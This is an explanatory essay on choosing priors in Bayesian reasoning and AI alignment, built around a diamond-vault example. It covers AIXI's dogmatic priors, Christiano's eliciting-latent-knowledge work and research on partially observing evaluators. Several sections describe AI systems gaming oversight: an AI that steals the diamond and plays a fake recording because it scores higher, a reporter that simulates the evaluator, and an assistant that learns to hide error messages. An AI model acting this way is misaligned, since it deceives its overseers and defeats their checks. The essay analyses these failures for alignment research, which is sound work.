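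It is also unclear how much simplicity contributes to the prior's success. Sterkenburg argues that Solomonoff's method is reliable in the long run because it gives every computable pattern some weight, and that it would be reliable even without a preference for simple patterns. His earlier paper, *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, concludes that the method does not justify preferring simpler theories. The method's distinguishing feature is its assumption that an effective procedure could produce the patterns in the data.

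### When the prior keeps an agent from learning

Leike and Hutter (2015) found in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that a bad choice of machine can do lasting damage to AIXI. AIXI is a theoretical agent that uses a Solomonoff-style prior over whole environments and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward, on a scale from 0 to 1.

For any routine that a computer could follow, Leike and Hutter construct a "dogmatic" prior. It gives a large weight to an environment that is identical to an ordinary one until the agent departs from the routine, after which the agent never receives any reward again. An agent that keeps to the routine therefore never sees evidence against this punishment. If the prior gives the punishing environment 1,000 times the weight of the ordinary one, the agent remains 99.9% sure of the punishment, and will keep to the routine as long as it expects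 an average reward above 0.001 from doing so.

The two environments share a cell for as long as the agent obeys. The agent could split the cell by disobeying once, but it expects that it would then lose all future reward. This prior still counts as universal because it gives every computable environment some weight. Leike and Hutter also construct a prior under which an agent with a finite lifetime considers every action equally good. With a suitable choice of machine, "do nothing" can score almost as high as possible on a measure of intelligence based on these priors.

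Leike and Hutter agree that such machines should be considered unnatural, but it is hard to define a natural machine in general. One proposed test accepts only machines that can run a reference machine's programs with a short translator. The rigged machine in the example above would pass, because it needs a translator of only about 10 bits. Requiring a short translator in the other direction as well would exclude some complicated routines, but somebody would still have to choose the reference machine. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to avoid this choice by ranking machines according to how easily they simulate one another, but the calculation has no stable solution. Leike and Hutter therefore call AIXI a relative theory, dependent on the choice of machine.

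### How much agreement objective Bayesians can still claim

These problems leave room for evidence to constrain the prior. The counterexamples mostly concern people who know almost nothing, but a vault's owner knows a good deal about diamonds, thieves and cameras. Anyone who knows that quiet nights greatly outnumber burglaries has a reason to give each method of faking a picture less weight than a quiet night. Setting the probability of tampering at 2% almost removed the effect of splitting a world, and most owners could at least roughly estimate that probability.

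Differences in knowledge may also explain why people disagree. The essay *Human priors, features and models, languages, and Solmonoff induction* describes a music fan who expects people to be kind and a prisoner who expects betrayal. Their expectations come from different experiences, and each would want the other's if they changed places. If most disagreements are like this, the owner and a suspicious neighbour could settle much of theirs by comparing what has happened to them. But they would still need a prior to decide how much one person's experience shows about another person's vault.

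Scientific practice also gives some support to the objective side. In the 1730s, Daniel Bernoulli calculated the probability that all six known planets would have orbits within 7.5 degrees of the sun's equator by chance. Van Fraassen reports that Bernoulli got about 3 in 10 million, while Buffon, who measured the angles differently, got about 1 in 10 million. Both concluded that the planets had a common origin. Scientists can often tolerate some disagreement about priors because their evidence is strong enough to outweigh it, but evidence that concerns only the coarse variable cannot outweigh a disagreement about probabilities within a cell.

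Perhaps the strongest argument for the objective side is that some coherent priors are plainly unreasonable. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Probability is Subjectively Objective* considers someone born with a prior that gives a lottery ticket a 90% chance of winning. This person can obey every law of probability and see no reason to change. Yudkowsky still holds that the probability really is one in a hundred million, and that most possible priors are probably wrong. He accepts that he is judging by his own prior, since nobody can judge without one. His argument explains why people feel entitled to reject bad priors, but it doesn't identify a single correct prior.

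Excluding bad priors may be enough in practice. Suppose all reasonable priors give odds between 10 to 1 and 1,000 to 1 that the diamond is there when the screen shows it. If q assigns probability 0.8 to the screen showing the diamond, the resulting probability that the diamond is there lies between 0.727 and 0.799. An assistant that calls the police when this probability falls below one half would make the same decision under every reasonable prior.

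### The subjective alternative

The subjective view goes back to Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage. As Sterkenburg describes it, a prior expresses a person's assumptions about how the world works, and no argument can justify those assumptions absolutely.

The view still requires coherence. One argument for this is that someone with incoherent probabilities can be led to accept bets that together guarantee a loss. Suppose someone gives a probability of 0.7 that the diamond is there and 0.5 that it is not. They should be willing to pay 70 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it is there, and 50 cents for one worth a dollar if it is not. If they buy both, they spend $1.20 and get back a dollar, because exactly one ticket will pay. But this argument doesn't show which coherent prior is correct. Betting at either the owner's odds of 91 to 1 or the system's even odds avoids a guaranteed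 loss.

Savage was not troubled by this. In a passage Neth quotes, he denies that all disagreement comes from dishonesty, bad reasoning or poor communication. The subjective view also explains why the objective rules ran into difficulty. Each rule required someone to choose a list of worlds, a background measure or a machine, and a subjective Bayesian would expect that choice to contain the assumptions the rule was meant to replace.

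A subjective Bayesian can't call a coherent prior irrational. They can say that they expect the lottery player to lose, refuse to lend the player money, and wait for the draw. But if a neighbour believes that thieves replaced the diamond years ago with a copy that no test will ever detect, no evidence can settle the disagreement. The owner and the neighbour can each say only that the other's prior seems absurd.

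Jaynes thought that a theory failed the most elementary test of consistency if it allowed two people with the same information to reach opposite conclusions. His objection is powerful when the two really do have the same information. But his rules don't identify which of them has made a mistake unless they already agree on how to describe the possibilities.

### What the two views imply for translation

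An objective Bayesian's prior is objective relative to a body of evidence. Even if only one rule for setting priors is correct, it could give different priors to a system trained on records full of burglaries and an owner who has lived for years on a quiet street. For inference, the rule should use all the relevant evidence available, including the system's training records if people can inspect them. Choosing whose prior to use then means deciding which evidence bears on this vault.

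A subjective Bayesian would start from the owner's prior and treat the system's weights as an expert's opinion. The owner should move towards the system's answer of 0.50 if the burglary records seem to describe the local area, and largely ignore it if they come from a much rougher city. So on both views, the owner should examine the records. The views differ if two owners examine the same records and still disagree, because on the objective view at least one of them must have made a mistake.

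Even if we had an objectively correct prior, it would not determine which beliefs we should attribute to a system. It would give the weights the system ought to have on its evidence, but the system may have different weights or none at all.

Evidence about how a system learns is more relevant here. Sterkenburg discusses a finding by Mingard and colleagues (2025) that small neural networks with random settings tended to compute functions that a standard compression method can describe briefly. He doubts that this brings us closer to a universal prior, but considers it a potentially important fact about these networks' biases. An auditor could use such facts to predict how a system is likely to fill in what its data leave open, whether or not anyone should fill it in the same way.

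## Answers computed with the human's prior

If the vault's owner uses their own prior, they still have to decide whether to apply it to the picture on the screen or to everything the system has worked out about the vault. A model Paul Christiano set out in 2021 makes this difference precise and gives a reason to worry that training would lead an AI to use only the picture.

### Two models of the same video

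Christiano describes a person's world model with three parts, written (S, P, O). S is the set of possible histories, each including details such as which objects were in a room and how they moved. P is a probability distribution over those histories, covering both how things probably started and how they tend to change. O maps each history to the video it would produce. In the vault, the histories are the worlds, P is the owner's prior π, and O is the function f that gives the picture on the screen.

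The AI has its own model, (S′, P′, O′). Both models produce the same kind of video, but S′ may divide the world differently from S. For example, the person might think in terms of solid objects, while the AI tracks small parts that join and separate.

A further function, Answer, takes a question and a distribution over the person's histories and returns a reply in ordinary language, such as "there was a cat, but it has probably just left". An idealised person who watches a video replies by Bayesian inference:

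HumanAnswer(question, video) = Answer(question, P(s | O(s) = video))

The intended answer begins in the AI's model instead. It relies on a correspondence, c, which turns each of the AI's histories into one the person would recognise, perhaps by grouping parts into objects:

IntendedAnswer(question, video) = Answer(question, c applied to P′(s′ | O′(s′) = video))

So the AI works out what probably happened, and c restates the conclusion in the person's terms.

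An AI could also give HumanAnswer, by predicting the video and then working out what a person would infer from it. This amounts to an indirect map from the AI's histories to the person's:

c*(s′) = P(s | O(s) = O′(s′))

The correspondence c returns a single human history, whereas c* returns a distribution over human histories, and that distribution comes from the person's prior.

### REAL and FAKE

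Christiano's example is a cat in a room with a hacked camera, but the vault works the same way. Let REAL′ be the history in the AI's model in which the diamond is there and the camera works, and FAKE′ the one in which a thief has taken the diamond and left a recording. REAL and FAKE are the matching histories in the owner's model.

| AI's history | Video | Result under c | Most probable result under c* |
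|---|---|---|---|
| REAL′ | a diamond | REAL | REAL |
| FAKE′ | a diamond | FAKE | REAL |

With the owner's prior from the four-world vault, c* gives the same distribution in both rows. It puts about 97.8% on the diamond being there with an intact camera, and about 1.1% on each of the two worlds with tampering. HumanAnswer therefore gives a probability of 0.989 that the diamond is there, even if the AI is certain that it is gone.

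The step from s′ to O′(s′) loses the distinction between REAL′ and FAKE′. They are separate histories in the AI's model, but O′ assigns them the same video, and every later step depends only on the video. Changing P can't restore the distinction. A more suspicious owner would get a lower number, but still the same one for both histories.

Even an answer computed with an accurate prior can fail to warn of a theft. If recordings account for 10% of the diamonds on the screen, a well-informed owner answers 0.9 every night. That is right on average, but on the night of a theft the intended answer would be 0.

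The average also stops being right if the AI chooses its actions by how they will look. Suppose one plan protects the diamond with probability 0.92, and otherwise the screen shows an empty pedestal. Another plan steals the diamond and plays a recording, so the screen always shows a diamond. HumanAnswer scores the first plan 0.92 × 0.989, or 0.91, and the second 0.989, so an AI that picked the plan with the higher score would steal the diamond. IntendedAnswer scores the plans 0.92 and 0.

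If the AI has seen nothing but the video, the two answers use the same evidence and differ only because the two models differ. IntendedAnswer is then the answer under the system's prior. The AI has a different kind of advantage when it has evidence the person lacks, such as knowledge of its own actions, or evidence the person can't interpret. Friedl and colleagues describe a drone that streams its camera and laser-scanner feeds to a person. The person receives every point the scanner measures but can't make sense of them, so the AI may judge shapes and distances far better.

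The intended map also discards information. If the AI's model includes bacteria and the person's does not, c drops the bacteria, and the person learns only that Alice is ill. Christiano at first thought this could be a severe problem, since tiny machines that people had no concept of might take control while the translated history looked normal. On reflection he thought it was probably manageable, because events that people can't understand matter only if they have consequences that people can understand. For example, machines that biased human decisions would leave a pattern in events that people thought were random, and an AI that understood the bias could report the pattern.

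### Why training might produce HumanAnswer

Christiano worried that training tends to find simple solutions and that HumanAnswer may be simpler than IntendedAnswer. An AI that predicts people well already needs some model of how they see the world, and HumanAnswer can reuse that model. IntendedAnswer also needs c, which could be very complicated.

One reply is that a network containing c might not need a separate description of the person's model, because the AI's model and c together largely determine what the person's model must be. The comparison is then between the length of c and the length of the person's model, given that both models describe the same world. If c takes 1,000 bits and the person's model takes 800, a simplicity prior like Solomonoff's would favour HumanAnswer by a factor of 2 to the power 200.

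Christiano thought it very plausible that the person's model would be shorter. People may arrive at their world models by something like a search for simple ones that predict well, and nothing similar keeps c short. But he was not very confident in this argument and suggested testing it on specific examples. He did not believe that human thought really works this way, but offered the model as a case that a good method should be able to handle. Mingard and colleagues' finding about small random networks somewhat supports the premise that training favours simple solutions, but it does not show which of the two descriptions is shorter.

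### Ways of recovering the intended map

The easiest solution would be for c to be simple. Christiano thought this was possible, and also explored several ways to make training more likely to produce c if it is not.

One was continuity. Histories close to FAKE′ include some in which the recording flickers and a person would notice it. The indirect map sends those to FAKE but sends FAKE′ itself to REAL, so a small change in the AI's history causes a large jump in the person's. To rule this out, Christiano considered requiring the map to respect changes that people can describe in words. If t is such a change, f′ applies it to the AI's histories and f to the person's, the condition is

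c(f′(t, s′)) = f(t, c(s′))

For example, let t be "the camera turns slightly to the left". In FAKE′ the screen is playing a recording, so turning the camera doesn't change the picture. The indirect map therefore still returns a history in which the camera points straight ahead. But if we translate FAKE′ into REAL first and then turn the camera, we get a history with a shifted view. The results differ, so the condition rules out the indirect map but not the intended one. However, using this condition requires learning f′, which acts on the AI's own histories. Christiano could not see how to do that without using the indirect map to translate the change from the person's model, which would bring back the error.

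A second remedy was to improve the observations by having AI helpers gather evidence in such elaborate ways that HumanAnswer, which has to model all of it, becomes more complicated than c. But if a helper builds a sensor out of tiny machines, people need to ask what its readings mean, which is another translation problem. An AI might also find a shortcut that predicts the outcome without modelling the helpers in detail. Christiano suspected that this approach would either succeed completely, because nobody could fool the sensors, or give the intended answer only a modest advantage. He also thought it would be strange to need new sensors to extract something the AI already knew.

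A third possibility is to grade the answers differently. HumanAnswer spreads its probability over every history that fits the video, so penalizing uncertainty could favour IntendedAnswer. But an AI could instead give whatever answer it expects the grader to reward most. IntendedAnswer could not earn a higher expected reward than this strategy, which Christiano thought would be about as simple as HumanAnswer.

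Christiano also suggested other ways to represent c. People might be able to read and check part of it, or both models could be related to a shared, more detailed description of reality, S*. Translation would then go from S′ to S* to S, without passing through the video. Another option was to give up on c and let the AI explain where the person's categories fit badly. For example, if Alice has a few unusual bacteria that won't make her ill, "ill" and "not ill" both leave something out. He did not have a working algorithm for any of these options.

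### From a correspondence to a reporter

In their later report on eliciting latent knowledge, Christiano and colleagues recast the problem as one of training. They considered adding a "reporter" to a predictor that would answer questions using the predictor's internal calculations, and asked how to train the reporter to answer honestly. In their main test case, the predictor and the person both reason with Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of variables and the probabilistic links between them.

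The direct translator does the job of c by calculating each of the person's variables from the predictor's. The human simulator resembles c*, except that the person it imitates also sees the planned actions. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say what the direct translator's functions should be in general, or even why we should expect them to exist.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" develops its ideas through a game in which a "builder" proposes a training strategy and a "breaker" describes a case where it fails. In one round, a person operates the vault, tries to fool the camera and then labels what happened. Suppose the camera has 100 software flaws that a person could think of. The operator exploits flaw 9, while an observer checks only flaws 12, 17 and 90. A reporter that copied the observer would give the wrong answer, so these labels favour an honest reporter over that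 one. But a reporter that used the same human model more thoroughly could check all 100 flaws and match every label, and still miss an attack that relied on physics people don't know.

The builder can respond by using AI assistants to teach people more physics. The breaker replies that gradient descent, the repeated small adjustments that train a neural network, may acquire some kinds of knowledge with less computation than any process people can follow. Both attempts give people a better prior, or better inference from it, but the bad reporter still starts from what people can see. The builder then proposes that people adopt the best-predicting model gradient descent can find. That could supply the missing knowledge, but the new model may have no variable for diamonds.

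After the report, the Alignment Research Center held a competition, received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000 in prizes and honourable mentions. In later work on the problem, it turned to formalising the "presumption of independence", roughly the habit of treating quantities as unrelated until someone finds a connection.

In 2026, Friedl and colleagues gave the worry about human simulators formal support with an impossibility theorem. Developers can't base feedback directly on something they don't observe. So if a training strategy doesn't favor any of the agents that perform optimally under every change to their environment, it may produce one that simulates the evaluation instead of reporting its beliefs. The theorem doesn't rule out strategies that use the agent's internals, or ones that usually work but come without a guarantee.

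Experimenters still use the distinction between the two reporters. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes training a language model under different levels of oversight, in the hope of later using what it knows about an ideal evaluator. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes adding an honest persona that reports on the main model.

### Using an evaluator's beliefs to interpret feedback

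A person's prior can also help an AI work out what the person values. In an early experiment, evaluators watched video of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. They sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because it looked like a grasp. A developer who knew that the evaluators believed they were seeing a grasp could interpret their approval as approval of grasping, and train the robot to grasp.

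Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains an AI to behave in ways that people prefer when they compare examples, and the standard method assumes that they can see what happened. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study evaluators who see only part of it. They put the evaluator's beliefs in a matrix, B. Each row corresponds to something the evaluator might observe, and lists the probabilities of the histories that could lie behind it. When the history fixes what the evaluator sees, a row plays the role of the within-cell weights. If G(s) is the value of history s to the evaluator, an observation o appears to be worth

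(B·G)(o) = Σs B(s | o) × G(s)

and the evaluator tends to prefer observations with higher apparent value.

In one of their examples, an assistant installs graphics drivers and can then try to install a second package, which works half the time. The evaluator reads only the log. The assistant can let error messages appear or suppress them. A successful installation is worth 11, a visible failure −4, a hidden failure −5, and stopping after the drivers 1. A hidden failure and stopping early leave the same log. If the evaluator thinks that such a log conceals a failure with probability h, it appears to be worth

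h × (−5) + (1 − h) × 1 = 1 − 6h

| Assistant's behaviour | True average value | Apparent value if h = 0.5 | Apparent value if h = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try, with errors visible | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try, with errors suppressed | 3 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |

Ordinary training maximises the apparent value, so an evaluator with h = 0.5 teaches the assistant to hide its errors. The assistant stops hiding them once h exceeds 5/6.

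More suspicion can also make the outcome worse. Suppose the second package works only 10% of the time. Stopping is then the best choice, with a value of 1, but an evaluator with h = 0.9 still rates the resulting log at −4.4. The assistant learns to try the installation openly, for an average value of −2.5, because the evaluator can see from the open failures that it isn't hiding anything. Lang and colleagues call the two problems "deceptive inflation" and "overjustification".

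A developer who knows B can instead look for values that explain the evaluator's choices. The choices can't distinguish G from G + N if B averages N to zero for every observation. But G has to come from adding up rewards for the individual states in a history, which limits what N can be. Lang and colleagues prove that the choices determine G, up to a constant that makes no difference to which behaviour is best, exactly when

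ker B ∩ im Γ = {0}

Here ker B is the set of functions that B averages to zero, and im Γ is the set of value functions that some assignment of rewards to states can produce. The condition is that the only function in both sets is zero.

The software example fails this condition. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors. If the evaluator thinks the two cases are equally likely, adding 10 to the value of one and subtracting 10 from the other doesn't change their choices. A developer could therefore know B perfectly and still conclude that the evaluator likes suppressed errors. In small simulations, Lang and colleagues accounted for B in four settings where ordinary training had failed. They obtained the best policy in three, but attributed one of those to luck because the choices did not determine the values.

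When the condition holds, small errors in B cause only small errors in the inferred values. The larger problem is that people don't assign probabilities to complete histories of a complicated environment, so nobody could write down B for a realistic case.

### Beliefs about features and the need for translation

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) replaces beliefs about whole histories with beliefs about features. Each feature has a reward and is present in a history with some strength, which may differ from the strength the evaluator believes it has. The evaluator's rating of the history is the sum, over all features, of believed strength times reward. The true value is the same sum with the true strengths.

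The ratings determine the true values if the features of every possible history are a weighted sum of feature combinations that some observation would lead the evaluator to believe in. The evaluator must sometimes notice each harmful feature that can occur, but doesn't have to be right every time.

In one example, an evaluator rates code that may be valid and may contain a security vulnerability. The evaluator misses the vulnerability in a valid program. If no other program appears to them to contain one either, their ratings are consistent with any reward for vulnerabilities, including a large positive one. Adding a program whose vulnerability they notice makes it possible to calculate the reward. Suppose they rate the first program 1 and the second, which seems to them to differ only in having a vulnerability, −3. The reward for a vulnerability is then −4. The first program also has one,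 so its corrected value is 1 − 4 = −3.

The correction depends on knowing both what the program contained and what the evaluator believed about it. Lang and Forré suggest getting both from a capable AI model's internal representations, which again requires a translation between ontologies. Let λ̂ be the model's representation of what happened and ε̂ its representation of what the evaluator thinks happened. λ and ε are the same two things in terms of the evaluator's own features. The proposal works if a single linear map, Ψ, satisfies both of these equations, and the evaluator's observations are varied enough to settle the values in the model's terms as well:

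Ψ(λ̂) = λ and Ψ(ε̂) = ε

Developers don't have to find Ψ, as long as it exists. They would train a linear readout to predict the evaluator's ratings from ε̂, then apply the readout to λ̂ to score what really happened.

The first equation requires much the same thing as Christiano's c. The second is more unusual because it also requires the model to represent the evaluator's mistakes in a compatible form. Lang and Forré call this the most speculative part of the proposal. They suggest showing the model only what the evaluator saw, prompting it to think like a typical evaluator, or using an earlier, less capable version of it. They cite sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into features people can often interpret, as evidence that a linear translation could exist. But finding a readable feature for vulnerabilities would not show that the model represents an evaluator's failure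 to notice a vulnerability. They also point out that a model may imitate a person in its output without doing so in its internal representations.

### Applying the prior to everything the system has detected

Both methods use the evaluator's beliefs to work out what the evaluator thought they were approving, then apply the inferred values to what actually happened. HumanAnswer uses the person's beliefs in place of the AI's knowledge of what happened.

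A person's prior can also contribute to an answer without replacing what the AI knows. Suppose the vault system has detected that someone tampered with the camera, but can't tell whether the diamond is still there. The owner's prior gives different answers depending on how much of this it receives:

| Information given to the owner's prior | Probability that the diamond is there |
|---|---|
| The screen shows a diamond | 0.91 / 0.92 ≈ 0.989 |
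| The screen shows a diamond and someone has tampered with the camera | 0.01 / 0.02 = 0.50 |

The owner's weights are the same in both rows. Let Y stand for everything the system has detected, including the picture X. The two kinds of answer are related by

π(H | X = x) = Σy π(Y = y | X = x) × π(H | Y = y)

where the sum covers the values of Y that are compatible with the picture. So the answer from the picture alone is an average over everything the system might have detected, weighted by how likely the owner thought each possibility was. In the vault, this is 0.978 × 1 for an intact camera plus 0.022 × 0.50 for a tampered one, or 0.989. But the system already knows which case it is in, so there is no reason to average over both. If it were only 90% sure of the tampering, Jeffrey's rule would give 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.50, or 0.55. If it had also detected the thief leaving with the diamond,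 the answer would be 0 and the owner's prior would not matter.

The owner's prior can be used this way only if the owner has some view about what the system detected. Most people know what it means to tamper with a camera, but the system might have detected a pattern of voltages that means nothing to the owner. The owner's prior then gives no probability for the diamond until somebody connects the pattern with possibilities the owner understands. Suppose an engineer finds that the pattern appears in a third of tampered cameras and in one in a thousand intact cameras, whether or not the diamond is there. With the owner's weights, the probability that the diamond is there would then fall from 0.989 to about 0.56. That result would depend on the engineer's two figures as well as the owner's prior.

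## Whether to use the human's beliefs, the system's, or corrected ones

Sometimes the thing a person cares about has no counterpart in a better model of the world, so no engineer can connect it with what a system has detected. An assistant then can't simply combine the person's values with the most accurate beliefs available.

### Values that depend on the person's model

In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth describes a dilemma about a person who wants ghosts to be happy. The person's model of the world may predict badly, but a better model may contain no ghosts. Convincing the person that the ghosts are happy would not help, because the person wants them to actually be happy. Improving the assistant's model doesn't remove the dilemma, because designers can't choose the person's model.

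Asking people to rank outcomes doesn't remove the dependence on their beliefs either. Suppose an AI shows someone pictures from several possible worlds. The person ranks a world low if they see mass graves, but misses killings that none of the pictures show. The AI may conclude that the person wants massacres kept out of the news. Ranking actions instead would require the person to predict what the actions will do, and some actions may not fit the person's model of the world at all. Wentworth suggests that genetic engineering would not have fit the model of someone in premodern times.

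A false belief can be hard to set aside when people use it to justify their values. The AI safety researcher Abram Demski gave an example in a 2021 follow-up to *The Pointers Problem*, in which people explain honesty, hard work and not murdering relatives as ways of keeping their ancestors' ghosts happy. If they learned that there are no ghosts, they might keep all these rules, drop the rules and keep only the pleasures they never justified by ghosts, or try to work out which rules they would have adopted anyway. An assistant might correctly predict which they would do, but they might not trust their own reaction and might want help thinking it through first.

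Demski also gives a more realistic example. People talk about depression as a single hidden condition, but many psychologists consider it a set of problems that reinforce one another. An assistant that understood those links might have no variable for depression. It shouldn't then convince people that they are cured, but it would be worse at helping them if it went back to the cruder human model.

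His solution starts from the patient's own beliefs. A patient can believe that a psychiatrist with a better theory judges depression more accurately than the patient does. Similarly, an assistant can use a model that lacks the person's concepts if the person has reason to believe that its estimates follow what the person cares about. The estimates must follow the true value, as the person understands it, and not the person's own estimate, which an assistant could match by fooling them. The vault's owner therefore doesn't need to share the system's categories, only to have a reason to expect its number to be high when the diamond is there and low when it is gone.

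### An assistant that acts on the person's beliefs

In 2018, Demski argued in *Policy Alignment* that an assistant should act on a person's beliefs as well as their values. His first premise is that a helpful assistant does what the person would want it to do. He sets irrationality aside by assuming that the person has coherent probabilities and utilities, where a utility is a number for how good a world is.

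The second premise is that such a person wants whichever action has the highest expected utility by their own probabilities. If e is the assistant's information and U(w) is the utility of world w to the owner, the score of an action a is

score of a = Σw π(w | the assistant does a when its information is e) × U(w)

where π is the owner's prior. The owner is judging a rule for what the assistant should do when it has information e. So the owner can approve of "call the police if you detect tampering" without knowing what the assistant has detected tonight.

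The third premise is that we can't separate a person's probabilities from their utilities using only their preferences. The Jeffrey-Bolker transformation, for example, gave two descriptions of one agent that fitted the same choices. Now suppose that the owner can also sell the diamond tonight, for a price with utility 0 under both descriptions, and the assistant is 70% sure the diamond will be safe if the owner keeps it.

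| Description of the owner | Keeping, by the owner's probabilities | Keeping, by the assistant's 70% | Selling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe with probability 0.5; utility 1 if safe, −1 if gone | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Safe with probability 0.75; utility 2/3 if safe, −2 if gone | 0 | −0.13 | 0 |

The owner is indifferent between keeping and selling the diamond under either description. But an assistant that takes only the owner's utilities and combines them with its own probability will keep it under the first description and sell it under the second, although the owner's preferences are the same. Demski concludes that the assistant should use the owner's probabilities and utilities together. He calls this policy alignment, in contrast to value learning, where an AI learns what people value and pursues it using its own beliefs.

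The third premise is open to challenge. An extra assumption about the owner, such as that a dollar is worth the same whether or not the diamond is there, can determine the owner's probabilities. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, suggested in reply to Demski that new information changes probabilities but not ideal utilities, which might also distinguish the two. If an approach like these works, an assistant could separate the owner's values from their beliefs, and would need another reason to keep the beliefs.

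Demski argues from a case where the AI and the people it serves have very different priors. Given the evidence so far, a plan looks very good under the AI's prior and very bad under the humans', and there is no time to find out who is right. A value-learning AI carries out the plan, but a policy-aligned AI doesn't. In the vault, the plan might be to send the diamond away with a courier.

| | Safe if it stays | Safe if the courier takes it |
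|---|---|---|
| Owner's probability | 0.99 | 0.30 |
| Assistant's probability | 0.50 | 0.95 |

Leaving the diamond in the vault lowers its chance of being safe by 0.45 if the assistant's figures are right, and sending it lowers the chance by 0.69 if the owner's are right. So someone who was sure that one set of figures was right, but didn't know which, should send the diamond only if they were more than about 61% confident in the assistant's. The example supports acting on the owner's beliefs if the assistant has not earned that much trust. Demski accepts that a value-learning AI might have set up safeguards earlier, because people want a say in big decisions.

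### Objections and replies

Shah objected that an AI that knew the winning lottery numbers should buy the ticket, even if it couldn't explain why and the person would have preferred it not to. Demski replied that this depends on whether the person thinks the AI is calibrated about lottery tickets, meaning it is right as often as its confidence implies. A person who thinks so will approve in advance of a rule to buy in such cases, while one who doesn't has no reason to want the purchase.

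The objection looks stronger than it is because the ticket is cheap. Suppose a ticket costs $1 and pays $1 million, and the person cares only about the average return. They should approve the purchase if they think more than one in a million such claims are correct, so a little trust is enough. If the AI wanted to spend $100,000 of their savings for the same prize, they would have to think it had more than a 10% chance of being right.

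Shah and Demski still disagreed about the ideal. Shah would be content with an AI that had the right utilities and a perfectly accurate prior, even if it couldn't give anyone a justification for that prior. Demski wouldn't call such an AI aligned in his sense, because people might reasonably think it overconfident and want to shut it down. Shah generally agreed with Demski's aim for practical reasons, but saw a danger in letting the AI win approval by explaining its plans. Explanations change what people believe, so the AI could manipulate the approval it was trying to win.

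Demski also offered a puzzle in which knowing more makes an AI do worse. A reliable predictor puts $1,000 in a box if it expects the AI to take only half the money, and $10 if it expects the AI to take it all. An AI that starts with a proof of how much the box holds has no reason to leave any, so it takes everything and gets $10. A person who didn't know the amount could prefer a rule of taking half, which would earn $500. Shah replied that the problem was building the proof into the AI's prior, and that without the proof, a value-learning AI with a good decision theory could also earn $500.

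A more obvious objection is that human beliefs are often poor. Demski answers that a person's prior includes how they would learn from evidence, so an AI that used it would act as if it had learned a great deal. If the person trusts an algorithm more than their own judgement, the AI can run it and use the results. The AI can also search more plans than the person could. But Demski concedes that human probabilities are probably incoherent, so the AI would still have to decide which parts of them to keep.

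The AI also needs its own beliefs, if only to work out what the person believes and wants. Demski thinks using them for this is less dangerous than using them to judge the plan. If the AI knows that people would strongly disagree with a plan, it will not carry it out, however good the plan looks to the AI. It can still go wrong by misjudging what people believe or want.

The harder problem is that the AI may have data that no person can interpret. Demski suggests choosing among short descriptions of what the AI might do, so that a person can at least use their prior to assess the description. He doesn't find this fully satisfactory, because people might not understand the description either, and it is unclear what would make a description correct. Policy alignment therefore still needs a translation into human concepts.

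Wei Dai thought Demski had left out the most important consideration, which is what probabilities are. Dai's *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009) describes four possibilities. Probabilities might be beliefs about which possible world is the only real one. If all possible worlds are real, probabilities might be beliefs about which one a person is in, or a measure of how much the person cares about each world. Or some worlds might be more real than others, with probabilities measuring how real each is.

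Dai thinks arbitrariness is a problem for all four, because a prior from before any observation should contain no information, yet any particular prior contains some. Dai leans towards the view that probabilities measure caring, because people are allowed to care about arbitrary things. A reader asked why people shouldn't then choose a prior on which everything turns out well. Dai answered that such a prior wouldn't match what people care about, because they also care about worlds where things go badly and want to make those better.

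If probabilities measure something objective, Dai would want an AI to use its greater intelligence to find the correct prior. If they measure caring, Dai might want it to learn and use the person's. Demski replied that a person who is unsure about such questions already has a prior that would change in response to good philosophical arguments, and that an AI using this prior might work hard to find those arguments. But he was not sure that a human prior contains anything worth making permanent.

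This dispute affects the vault less than it might seem to. Suppose the owner thinks that thieves never use recordings, but would change their mind after reading the police records. The owner is mistaken about thieves, not indifferent to worlds where they use recordings. An assistant that has read the records should therefore use that evidence, even if probabilities measure caring. The interpretation of probabilities matters when two people share all their evidence and still disagree.

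So far we have considered only one owner. In a 2020 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk, Andrew Critch discusses how an assistant should make a series of decisions for people with different beliefs. The decisions should be Pareto optimal, which means that no alternative would be better for one person, by that person's own estimate, without being worse for another.

One way to meet this condition is to maximise a weighted sum of the people's expected utilities, using each person's own prior. Each observation then multiplies a person's weight by the probability they had given it. Suppose two co-owners start with equal weights, and one gives a probability of 0.92 to a diamond appearing on the screen while the other gives 0.46. Once it appears, the first person's wishes count twice as much as the second's. If the co-owners instead hold the two priors from the four-world vault, they give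 the picture probabilities of 0.92 and 0.90. Their weights then stay almost equal, although their probabilities for the diamond itself now differ by 0.489. The method gives more weight to whoever better predicted the screen, but those predictions carry no information about whose within-cell weights are better.

The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, brings up work begun by the economist Robert Aumann, according to which persistent disagreement between two people is irrational. Aumann's theorem assumes that the two people start from the same prior, so it doesn't apply to co-owners with different priors.

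### The beliefs people would endorse on reflection

Demski later revised his proposal to address the complaint about poor human beliefs. He proposed that the AI use the prior people would endorse on reflection, rather than one extracted from their behaviour or brains. People have already found that things they valued don't exist, and have replaced old categories with new ones. An AI could learn how they think they should handle such cases, which may differ from how they usually do.

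Demski gave another argument for including the person's prior. If an AI believed that the moon was made of blue cheese, people would have reason to distrust its plans even if it understood their values perfectly. But if people do trust an AI's model, an AI that used their prior would trust the model too, so he thinks using their prior loses nothing.

That is true by the people's own estimate. But an owner who wrongly distrusts a reliable system loses something if the assistant shares the distrust, unless reflection would correct it. In the courier example, the loss could be a 0.45 chance of keeping the diamond. The revised proposal therefore depends on how much reflection would improve people's beliefs, and on whether an AI can predict the result before they reflect.

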